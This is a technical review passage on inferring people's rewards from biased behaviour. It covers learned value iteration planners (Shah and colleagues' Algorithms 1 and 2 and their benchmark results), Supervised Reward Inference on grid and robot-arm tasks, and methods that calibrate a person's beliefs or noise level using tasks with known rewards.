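To evaluate the likelihood once, the observer must work out what the planner D_θ would do for one reward in one world. With 1,000 settings of θ, 1,000 candidate rewards per task and five tasks, an exhaustive search has to solve 5 million planning problems. This count relies on treating the tasks separately once θ is fixed. Otherwise, the search would have to consider 10¹⁸ combinations of θ and the five rewards. Even 1,000 candidate rewards is very few, because if each of 20 squares on a grid can be worth one of three amounts, there are about 3.5 billion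 reward functions.

Planning itself also takes a lot of computation. Dubey and colleagues note that the computation needed for exact planning in their game grows exponentially with the number of steps the player looks ahead. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a 2024 paper on inferring goals, the computation needed for exact inference is proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the planning budget per step, and T is the number of observed steps.

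Modeling the limits on people's planning can reduce this computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that forms and revises its plans as it acts, with limited resources for planning. An observer simulating this agent needs to do only as much planning as the agent would. Jacob and colleagues reduce the computation further with "anytime" algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search to depth 20 passes through every smaller depth, so one run supplies the predictions for all 20 budgets.

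Other methods avoid searching exhaustively or planning from scratch for every candidate. Abels and colleagues use a random walk that mostly visits plausible parameter settings. Banerjee and colleagues reuse one trained driving network for all the sets of objects a driver might notice. Simulating the consequences of 166 such sets took about an hour on one graphics processor, after which a laptop could estimate one driver's weights in three and a half minutes. This speed depends on knowing the rewards, because the network has learned to drive well for one reward function and would need retraining for another.

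Dubey and colleagues train a neural network to output the posterior directly from the behaviour. It ranked the trees in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with much less computation. But its training examples were exact posteriors, which still required solving the planner for each one. The network can also learn only about biases that the simulator contains.

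## Learning the planner with a neural network

An observer who learns the planner itself from behaviour doesn't need a list of biases. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, by searching for the weights that best reproduce what the demonstrator does. They call their findings mixed. The learned planners led to better rewards than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator did, but the network plans only approximately, and they concluded that the loss from this outweighed the gain from learning. Their full results support that conclusion for only some demonstrators.

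Like the planner D, the network must take a world model and a reward function and return a policy. It must also be differentiable, which means that the policy changes smoothly as any weight or reward changes. The observer can then calculate which way to adjust each weight and reward to bring the predictions closer to the observed behaviour.

### Value iteration on a grid

Networks that recognise images slide a small filter across a picture. At each position they multiply the numbers under the filter by its weights and add up the results. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Value Iteration Networks* that value iteration on a grid uses the same arithmetic, because the worth of a move is a weighted sum of the values of the neighbouring squares.

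Suppose a move east succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips north or south with equal probability, and γ is 0.95. The filter for moving east then has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on the eastern neighbour and 0.095 on each of the northern and southern ones. Sliding it across the grid and adding the rewards gives the Q-value of moving east from every square. A value iteration network has one such filter for each action. It sets each square's new value to the highest Q-value there and repeats these steps a fixed number of times. A final layer turns the last Q-values into action probabilities.

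Training sets the filter weights, which need not match the true transition probabilities. An overconfident planner with exponent n = 2 would have weights of about 0.92 and 0.014 instead of 0.76 and 0.095. A planner with γ = 0.7 would have weights of 0.56 and 0.07. The filters fit hyperbolic discounting less well, because applying the same filter repeatedly shrinks a distant reward by the same factor at each step, as exponential discounting does. Shah told Filan that his networks could not compute the simulated biases exactly but would come very close.

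Tamar and colleagues trained their network on optimal paths and tested it on new maps. On 28 × 28 grids, it reached the goal in 97 per cent of trials, compared with 74 per cent for an ordinary image network. Using the same filters in every round helps when data are scarce. With a fifth of the training data on 16 × 16 grids, the success rate was 98 per cent with shared filters and 92 per cent with separate filters for each round.

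The design also limits what the network can learn about a person. In each round, information about a reward travels only one square further. Shah and colleagues used 10 rounds on grids of 14 × 14 squares, so a reward much more than ten squares away doesn't affect the predicted move. The filters are also the same everywhere, so they can't represent a wall that blocks one particular move. Tamar and colleagues found that their network handles obstacles by computing internal rewards from the map, with large negative values at the obstacles.

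Shah's network was slow to learn good planning at first. He told Filan that he tried to work out the weights by hand and found that his architecture could not express optimal planning. Adding a layer to the part that computes the internal rewards fixed this, and the trained network also improved a great deal.

### Fitting the planner, the rewards or both

Write f_θ for the network with weights θ. Its policy for task i is f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ), and the *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly this policy matches the observed one:

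L = −Σ πᵢ(a | s) · log f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ)(a | s),

where the sum runs over tasks, states and actions. If the demonstrator always goes east from some square, a predicted probability of 0.9 for going east adds 0.11 to the loss, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3. *Gradient descent* reduces the loss by calculating how it responds to each adjustable number, moving every number a little in the direction that helps, and repeating this many times.

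Shah and colleagues build their algorithms from three operations:

- *Train-Planner* keeps the rewards fixed and adjusts the weights θ.
- *Train-Reward* keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards.
- *Train-Jointly* adjusts the weights and the rewards at the same time.

Train-Reward searches for the input that would have led the network to produce the observed output. Shah and colleagues compare it to a technique for image classifiers in which researchers search for the picture that most strongly activates a part of the classifier.

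Gradient descent avoids the exhaustive search that made the Bayesian calculation require so much computation. On a 14 × 14 grid, each step adjusts up to 196 rewards at once, and the observer never has to list the candidate reward functions. However, the method returns only one reward function per task and, unlike Bayes' rule, does not show how many others would fit equally well.

### Learning from known rewards

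Algorithm 1 uses tasks with known rewards to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The observer runs Train-Planner on these tasks, freezes the planner's weights, and then runs Train-Reward on the tasks with unknown rewards.

The rewards are fixed while the planner is training, so a negated planner would fit badly. So would an indifferent planner, which would have to predict where the demonstrator is going from the position of the walls alone. In principle, a large enough network could memorise the policy for each map, but a small set of filters has little capacity to do this, and Shah and colleagues also penalise large weights. Shah told Filan that using a single network for all the tasks works like a preference for simple planners. He had earlier said that the idea of "the same" planner requires such a preference.

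Known rewards are hard to find outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, a method from experimental economics. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, however much the person values the prize. This works only for people who weigh probabilities correctly. Someone who overestimates small chances might value the second ticket less than the first, so the method assumes that people don't have one of the biases in question.

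### Starting from an optimal planner

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and relies on the near-optimality assumption instead. It has three stages:

1. The observer generates random worlds and rewards, computes the optimal policies, and runs Train-Planner until the network imitates an optimal planner.
2. With these weights frozen, the observer runs Train-Reward on the demonstrator's behaviour. This gives the rewards that the demonstrator would have if their planning were optimal.
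3. Starting from these weights and rewards, the observer runs Train-Jointly, which can now change the planner as well.

The near-optimality assumption affects the third stage only through its starting point, not through the loss it minimises. A simplified planner with a single parameter θ shows how the starting point can determine the result. In this example, the demonstrator's log-odds of turning right are θ · r, where r is the extra reward for turning right. The demonstrator pursues reward if θ is positive and avoids it if θ is negative.

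If the observed log-odds are 1, the loss could be (θr − 1)², which is zero both at θ = 1, r = 1 and at θ = −1, r = −1. Gradient descent from θ = 1 and r = 0 raises r and ends with both numbers positive, while gradient descent from θ = −1 and r = 0 lowers r and ends with both negative. To move between these two kinds of solution, θ would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 1. Gradient descent with small steps doesn't raise the loss back to 1, so θ keeps the sign it started with.

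The third stage can correct the planner only if the second stage leaves some behaviour unexplained. If the reward could depend on the action as well as the square, the theorem of Cao and colleagues suggests that suitable rewards could explain almost any behaviour, leaving no misfit from which to correct the planner. Shah and colleagues allow the reward to depend only on the square. A demonstrator with five available actions can supply up to four independent probabilities per square, but each square has only one unknown reward. A wrong planner can therefore fail to fit the behaviour no matter what the rewards are, and this misfit contains information about the bias. The restriction doesn't help determine the reward's sign, since −r also depends only on the square.

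In this algorithm, "close to optimal" refers to how far gradient descent moves the weights from those of an optimal planner. Filan objected that the strength of the assumption then depends on how long the training runs and how large the steps are. He suggested adding a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner's weights. Shah replied that he had tried initialisation first and it had worked reasonably well, but agreed that a penalty would probably be easier to control. Neither approach measures how close the planner's behaviour is to optimal, which is what the assumption is about, since a small change in the weights can alter many decisions and a large one may alter none.

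### Twelve demonstrators on random grids

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal agent, the five biased agents described earlier, and a version of each of these six with Boltzmann noise. Each grid had 14 × 14 squares, at least half of them free of walls. Seven squares carried a positive or negative reward, and the agent could reach all of them from its starting point. It could move in four directions or stay still. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, who later reran the benchmark in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), list its default settings as a start in the centre, transition noise of 0.2, a penalty of 0.01 per move and a discount factor of 0.95.

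For each demonstrator, the observer received 8,000 policies, each from a different task. Algorithm 1 trained the planner on 7,000 of them and their rewards, then inferred the rewards of the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received all 8,000 without any rewards and simulated another 7,000 optimal policies for its first stage. The results are averages over 10 runs with different random seeds.

The two algorithms were compared with two baselines, one that assumes the demonstrator is optimal and one that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. For each baseline, a value iteration network learned to imitate a simulated agent of the assumed kind, and Train-Reward then inferred the rewards. All four methods therefore had the same sort of approximation error, which isolates the effect of learning the planner. But Shah pointed out to Filan that someone who only wanted to assume a Boltzmann-rational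 demonstrator wouldn't need a network and would get better results without one.

Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by planning optimally for it and calculating how much true reward the resulting behaviour would earn, as a percentage of the maximum. An agent that knows the best square can walk there and stay. Shah told Filan that the score therefore depends mostly on identifying the square with the highest reward, though collecting other rewards on the way also counts. If the best square is worth 10 and the inferred reward function leads the agent to one worth 8, the score is close to 80 per cent, even if most of the other rewards are wrong. Random guessing scores about zero, because the positive and negative rewards roughly balance.

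| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
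| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive hyperbolic | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated hyperbolic | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** | **71.9** |

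### What learning the planner gained

On average, learning the planner recovered more reward than either fixed assumption. Algorithm 1 recovered 89.5 per cent of the attainable reward and Algorithm 2 recovered 86.4 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and 67.0 per cent for assuming an optimal one. Shah and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that learning an unknown bias is better than assuming the wrong one.

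Most of the gain, however, comes from handling noise. For the six demonstrators without noise, Algorithm 1, Algorithm 2 and the assumption of optimality all average about 87 per cent. For the six noisy demonstrators, the assumption of optimality drops to 47 per cent, because assuming optimality means explaining random moves by rewards. For the same six, the Boltzmann assumption averages 85 per cent, Algorithm 2 averages 86 and Algorithm 1 averages 92.

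Suppose an observer knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly. This observer would average 85.7 per cent over all twelve demonstrators, almost as much as Algorithm 2. Algorithm 1 averages nearly four points more than this observer, but practically all of that advantage comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Its gains and losses on the other ten demonstrators cancel out.

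The third stage of Algorithm 2, joint training, shows the same pattern. Without it, the method is identical to assuming optimality. Adding it raised the score from 8.5 to 91.3 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who has no bias, but changed the score by at most about one point for the five biased demonstrators without noise. The network therefore seems to have learned mainly that some demonstrators are noisy. The clearest evidence that a network learned a systematic bias is Algorithm 1's result for hyperbolic discounters, where it beat both fixed assumptions with and without noise.

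The gains may be small partly because the biases did little harm in this test. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer who assumes optimality can still identify the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually gets there, and the score depends on little else. The myopic demonstrator is a harder case. Without noise, it walks to a nearby reward and stays there, so its behaviour shows little about which of two distant rewards it would prefer, and Algorithm 1 scored only 81.0 per cent. With noise, the score was 95.6 per cent, probably because the demonstrator stays more reliably on a square that it values more.

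Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 2 scored higher than Algorithm 1 for six of the twelve demonstrators. Shah and colleagues attribute this to Algorithm 2's initial assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, which Algorithm 1 doesn't make and which is a good guess for most of the demonstrators in the test. An observer could combine the two algorithms by training the network first on simulated optimal behaviour and then on tasks with known rewards, but the published results don't include this combination.

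Algorithm 2 needed its starting point. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards jointly without it, the average score fell to 2.6 per cent. A version that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards scored −3.9. The joint version scored 2.6 for each of the twelve demonstrators, with the same margin of error each time, which suggests that the plans based on its inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour it had seen.

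### The cost of approximate planning

To measure the effect of the neural network's inaccuracy, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, soft value iteration. It uses the smooth function log Σ exp(Q) in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation, so gradient descent can still adjust the rewards. This planner needs no training because it assumes a demonstrator without systematic bias.

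For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the attainable reward, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1. The paper's text gives 86.2 for Algorithm 2, but the full results table lists that score for the version that alternates between planner and rewards after an optimal start. Joint training, which is how the paper defines Algorithm 2, scored 88.5. The discrepancy matters little to the argument, because the exact planner leads by about 10 points or more either way.

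Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The results for demonstrators without noise support this. The exact planner scored higher than both algorithms for all six of these demonstrators, including the five whose biases it did not model. It beat Algorithm 1 by about 5 to 15 points, while Algorithm 1 gained at most 4.7 points over the assumption of optimality for any of them.

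This comparison doesn't support the conclusion for noisy demonstrators. The exact planner scored 8.7 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and about 48 per cent for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9 per cent, well below both learning algorithms. The network that assumed optimality failed in much the same way, scoring 8.5 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the cause is probably the assumption about noise rather than the accuracy of the planning.

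A fairer test would use an exact planner with a suitable noise level. Shah's remark about assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator implies that such a planner might well beat the learned planners for noisy demonstrators too, but Shah and colleagues report no such test. Real people are noisy, so the half of the experiment with noisy demonstrators, where the question remains open, is arguably more relevant.

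### Good predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicts behaviour. They moved the walls, left the rewards where they were, and used each method's planner with its inferred rewards to predict the demonstrator's actions on the new grid. The results for the optimal demonstrator were as follows.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly (%) | Attainable reward recovered (%) |
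|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| Algorithm 2 | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Alternating training without the optimal start | 63.0 | −4.2 |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Assume optimal | 61.3 | 87.3 |
| Assume Boltzmann | 59.8 | 73.9 |
| Exact planner | 25.7 | 98.1 |

The exact planner made the worst predictions but recovered the most reward, while the method with the best predictions recovered almost none. The exact planner's Q-values may have ranked the squares correctly without giving the right action probabilities. Many squares also have several equally good actions, but this limits the accuracy of every method, so it doesn't explain why the exact planner predicted so much worse than the others.

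The first row is easier to understand. The planner is the same in all tasks, and the position of the walls doesn't determine where the demonstrator is heading, so the inferred rewards must contain some information about the destination. But without an optimal start, higher numbers need not mark the squares the demonstrator wants more. The network could mark the destination with a low number and learn to predict movement towards low numbers, or use a more complicated code that its planner can decode. Its predictions would be excellent, but an optimal planner that took the same numbers as rewards would go to the wrong places.

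This experiment illustrates Christiano's point about predictive accuracy. Even testing on new worlds didn't reveal the wrong decomposition, because the test kept the planner and the rewards together, and any encoding specific to the pair still worked. An observer who chose between these seven methods by testing their predictions would pick the one in the first row. The observer would need some tasks with known rewards to discover that this method's inferred rewards are useless.

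### Limits of the experiment

Shah and colleagues call their reliance on simple simulated problems a core limitation. Simulation gave them the true rewards for comparison and more data than anyone could easily collect from people. A person who completed one known-reward task a day would need 19 years to complete the 7,000 that Algorithm 1 used. That would still produce less data than the simulation, because each of the 7,000 policies specified what the demonstrator would do from every free square, whereas one walk across the grid visits only some of them. Shah and colleagues say the algorithms can work with individual walks instead of full policies, but they did not test this or how the scores change with fewer tasks.

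The experiment also tested a weaker kind of transfer than the definition of D requires. Shah explained to Filan that the transition probabilities were the same in all the grids, and that the network could learn a distorted version of them. It did not learn how the demonstrator distorts probabilities in general. If the network learned from an overconfident person on grids where 20 per cent of moves go astray, it would have no basis for predicting how that person would judge an icy path where 50 per cent do. A planner of known form, such as one with the exponent n, would apply directly to the icy path.

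For future work, Shah and colleagues propose learning a prior over planners from many demonstrators and inferring a person's beliefs along with their goals.

### Better networks for planning

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners did, and several later designs do plan better. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) reports that value iteration networks often swing between good and bad performance during training and that the outcome can depend on the random seed. It treats the rounds of value iteration as steps of a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, and replaces the usual update with one that controls how much of this information to keep. This made training more stable and less sensitive to the seed.

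Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, address fixed filters and short horizons. They found that in mazes of 35 × 35 squares, the original network never reached the goal if the route took more than 60 steps. Their version computes a separate filter for each square from the map, so it can represent a wall next to that square. It also runs for up to 5,000 rounds. Training such a deep network is difficult because the signal that guides the adjustments fades as it passes back through the layers, so they compare the network's predictions with the correct actions at many intermediate rounds as well as at the end. Their network had a success rate of about 100 per cent in the smaller mazes and could plan routes of 1,800 steps in mazes of 100 × 100 squares.

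These networks would remove some of the approximation error that hurt Algorithms 1 and 2, but neither paper uses them to infer the rewards of biased demonstrators. Wang and colleagues' method would need changes to do this. Its training uses the length of the shortest route to the goal to decide which intermediate rounds to check, and an observer who doesn't yet know the goal can't calculate that length. More accurate planning would not remove the need for known rewards or an optimal start. In the experiment without an optimal start, the network predicted behaviour better than any other method but recovered almost no reward.

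Until differentiable planners improve, Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. The driving study by Banerjee and colleagues does this by using a neural network for planning and a few interpretable weights to describe the bias. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) includes differentiable and exact planners as classes in a general framework, and parameterizes both by a reward, a discount factor and a model of the transitions. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from policies, without a planner. When they reran the benchmark, this method matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every demonstrator.

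## Predicting rewards directly after training on tasks with known rewards

Algorithm 1 uses known-reward tasks to learn how a demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, then searches for a reward that would explain new behaviour. Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), a method by Schwarzer and colleagues, trains a network on the same kind of data to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. If demonstrators who circle a spot on the left usually want something on the right, the network can learn this rule without a model of why they do it.

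### Two networks and one objective

For each training task, the observer has recorded trajectories and a separate list of states labelled with their rewards. The trajectories can be sequences of observations without the demonstrator's actions.

A *task encoder* f reads the trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N and compresses them into a list of numbers ψ that represents the task. A *state-reward model* g takes ψ and a state s and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both networks by gradient descent to minimise the average squared error

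E[(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s))²],

where the average runs over tasks and labelled states. For a new task, the observer encodes the new trajectories once and then uses g as the reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning. Predicting the reward one state at a time avoids having to assume a formula for it. Schwarzer and colleagues think that human rewards in complex environments are unlikely to follow a known one.

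The labelled states need not lie on the trajectories, because g uses the trajectories only to identify the task. The labels train g to predict the reward wherever a helper might go, and a helper that does better than the demonstrator will visit states the demonstrator never reached. If someone always gives up halfway to a goal, labels taken from their path would contain no information about the goal itself. Once the observer knows a training task's reward function, it can easily add labels by evaluating that function at as many states as needed.

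### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI becomes *Bayes-optimal* as the number of training tasks grows. This means that its policies earn, on average, as much as any policy chosen from the same observed behaviour could. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The states, observations and actions form compact sets (roughly, bounded ones that include their edges), the reward is continuous, and total returns are bounded.
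- The networks' parameters also form a compact set, and there is a common limit on how sharply the predictions can change between similar inputs.
- Some setting of the parameters gives the correct average reward for every state and set of trajectories, and training finds the setting with the lowest possible squared error.
- The training tasks come from the same distribution as the new task, including the way demonstrators behave, and the labelled states cover the whole state space.

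The proof has three steps. First, the mean minimizes expected squared error, so with enough tasks g approaches the average reward of a state across all tasks in which a demonstrator might have behaved this way. Second, a policy's return is a sum of rewards, so its average return over the possible reward functions equals its return under the average reward function. The best plan for the average reward function is therefore the best plan given the uncertainty. Third, if g is wrong by at most δ in every state, the resulting plan's expected return is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best plan, which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01.

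A Bayes-optimal prediction can still be wrong. On the two-lane grid, someone who prefers snacks and a naive discounter who prefers the restaurant both walk to the kiosk. Suppose that in 60 per cent of the training tasks with this walk the kiosk was worth 10 and the restaurant 4, and in the rest the values were reversed. SRI would predict 7.6 for the kiosk and 6.4 for the restaurant. A helper would then take everyone who walks this way to the kiosk, which is the best choice without further information but the wrong one for 40 per cent of them.

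The predicted values also describe a person with a mild preference, who doesn't exist in the example. The helper can't tell from these values that asking a question would raise the expected reward from 7.6 to 10, but an observer who used Bayes' rule and kept the full range of possible rewards could.

The 60 per cent figure comes from the training tasks, so those tasks act as the prior over both rewards and planners. This prior is reliable only if new demonstrators resemble those in the training data.

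### Results on the grid benchmark

To run SRI on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, Schwarzer and colleagues gave the network a complete policy instead of trajectories. For each square, the network received the demonstrator's action probabilities, the square's coordinates and whether it was a wall. It then predicted the rewards of all squares at once. In each of 30 trials, they used 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

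SRI scored close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and had a higher overall average than Algorithm 1. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that SRI did better because it avoids errors from both the approximate planner and the search for a reward that fits that planner. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that approximate planning worsens results.

Part of SRI's advantage may also come from learning, from thousands of reward maps, that a typical map has seven non-zero squares and how large their rewards usually are. Algorithm 1 uses the known rewards only to train its planner. The benchmark favours a method that can learn such regularities because it generates the training and test tasks in the same way.

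### Misleading demonstrations for a robot arm

The other experiments used Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the *reach* task, the arm must move to a hidden goal position. In the *pick-place* task, it must grasp an object and carry it to the goal. The score, averaged over time, is 1 at the goal, 0 at the starting distance, and negative if the arm or object ends up farther away than it started. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.96 for reach and 0.90 for pick-place.

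Schwarzer and colleagues programmed several misleading demonstrators. In the *hard* version, the arm circles the goal's reflection through a fixed central point. Three standard imitation methods, which assume good demonstrations, scored between −0.93 and −1.81 on the reach task with these demonstrators. These methods had no known-reward tasks to learn from, so the comparison shows how much a wrong assumption hurts performance rather than which algorithm is better.

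| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The standard errors are at most 0.02 for reach but up to 0.09 for pick-place, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.71 is probably due to chance. For reach, training on 80 tasks worked nearly as well with 1,000 labels per task as with 10,000. Pick-place needed far more data. In a separate test, the pick-place demonstrators only gestured towards the goal, without touching the object. SRI still scored 0.82, since the gesture showed where the object should go and the labelled states supplied the rest of the reward.

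A consistent mistake did less damage than noise. Another kind of demonstrator reached for a point whose horizontal position was

t = o + α(g − o),

where g is the goal's horizontal position and o is a fixed central point. At α = −1 the arm goes to the mirror image, and the network can learn to reverse this. At α = 0 it goes to the same horizontal position whatever the goal is, so no method could infer where the goal lies horizontally. The theorem would still hold in that case, but the best possible guess would be poor.

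SRI failed mainly where the labelled states did not cover everything a policy might explore. Training minimises the average error, but reinforcement learning searches for states with high predicted reward, including those where the prediction is too high. In pick-place, fitting the large bonus for success also tended to make the network less accurate on the small rewards for grasping, and the resulting policies often failed to pick up the object. This bonus makes the reward jump, so the theorem, which requires a continuous reward, doesn't strictly apply to the task.

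All these demonstrators followed short scripts in a world that stayed the same, and only the three coordinates of the goal were hidden. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to predict just those coordinates and let a hand-written controller move the arm, 80 training tasks were enough to score 0.93 for reach and 0.76 for pick-place. Knowing the form of the reward greatly reduced the data needed, but an observer of real people rarely knows that form.

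### A learned planner or a learned inverse

An inverse map infers rewards from behaviour but, unlike a learned planner, can't predict what a person would do in a new world. A system that helps the person may not need that prediction, because once it has inferred the reward it can plan well by other means.

The inverse map is more limited in the behaviour it can handle. If a demonstrator moves to a place with different obstacles, the same reward may lead to movements that the network never saw in training, and the theorem no longer applies. A planner of the right form could handle the change, but this advantage is smaller for the networks of Shah and colleagues, which were tied to one set of transition probabilities.

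The inverse map can use behaviour that isn't an attempt to reach the goal, such as the gestures in the pick-place experiment. A value iteration network could hardly represent these gestures, because it assumes that the demonstrator moves towards reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a variant that predicts the best actions directly. It often needed fewer training tasks, but its output is a policy, so it fails when the environment changes.

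### Where known rewards come from

Both routes need tasks with known rewards. Some games qualify, since a chess player presumably wants to win. Experimenters can also pay people for results or tell them what to aim for. A few preferences are nearly universal and can be assumed. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Milliken and Hollinger (2017), who estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

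An observer could also ask people what they wanted, as one might ask a smoker who wishes to quit. Their answers may identify a goal, but they seldom give a numerical reward for each state. Answering is also a behaviour, so a bias may have affected the answers too.

### Fitting a person's beliefs about physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used instructed tasks to find out how people misjudge the effects of their actions. Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational but plans with believed transition probabilities T̂ that may differ from the true ones. For each task i, with known reward rᵢ,

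Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · (rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)).

Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share one T̂. The method searches for the T̂ that makes the observed actions most probable.

One task is not enough to identify T̂, the person's belief about where each action leads. If a person only ever heads for one target, a belief that each chosen action leads straight there would explain whatever they do. That explanation fails when the person takes the same action in the same place while heading for different targets, because the action would have to lead to several places at once. In simulations on a grid of 49 squares, where the demonstrator had mixed up the movement buttons, the estimate of T̂ became more accurate as the number of tasks grew.

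Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated beliefs to infer unknown rewards from the simulated demonstrator's behaviour. Ordinary IRL, which assumes the demonstrator knows the true dynamics, failed. A method that estimated the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. They add that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

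They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks, and each person attempted each task five times. Players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this finding to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected a button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

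With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. However, the craft flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, and slower flight alone might make landing easier. People with slow reactions might also play as if the game were slow, even if they understood its physics perfectly. The assistant could help these players too, but it would be wrong to attribute their difficulty to a false belief.

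### Fitting a noise level

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted only the noise level λ. They showed a person a reward function, asked for demonstrations that would score well under it, and chose the λ that made those demonstrations most probable. They then used this λ to infer other rewards from the same person's behaviour.

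Their analysis shows why assuming too little noise is worse than assuming too much. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−1/λ), which is 0.37 for λ = 1 but only 0.00005 for λ = 0.1. An observer who assumes λ = 0.1 would nearly rule out the true reward after one such choice. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation for any λ, so assuming extra noise does less harm.

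A fitted noise level can partly make up for a bias that the observer doesn't model. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was myopic and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. Regret was 0.37 when the observer assumed λ = 1, 0.11 when λ was fitted and 0.05 when the exact biases were known, on a scale where 0 is the best possible regret and 1 is that of random behaviour. Fitting did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For them, the best-fitting λ varied between reward functions, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks could be wrong for a new task.

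Seven people took part in a study on a grid of coloured squares. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. For each of five reward functions, every participant steered a marker across the grid five times under time pressure and compared five pairs of finished routes. Ghosal and colleagues fitted λ to four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth.

Compared with assuming λ = 1, this improved inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The study's 35 results come from only seven people, so if the tests treated the results as independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

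Five or nine instructed tasks are enough to fit λ or a game-speed parameter, but SRI used at least 80 in the robot experiments. Training a shared network on many people can reduce the burden on each new person, because only a short personal description then has to be fitted. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) does this for people who correct a simulated car as it drives. New participants complete calibration tasks with known correct answers, such as the shortest path to a goal, and the method adjusts their later corrections. Each calibration task must have a single best solution, which many ordinary tasks do not have.

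### Told goals and a person's own goals

The main doubt about all these methods is whether people plan the same way for an assigned goal as for one of their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes an experimenter can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They report that calibration has worked well in a driving simulator but expect it to be difficult in other settings.

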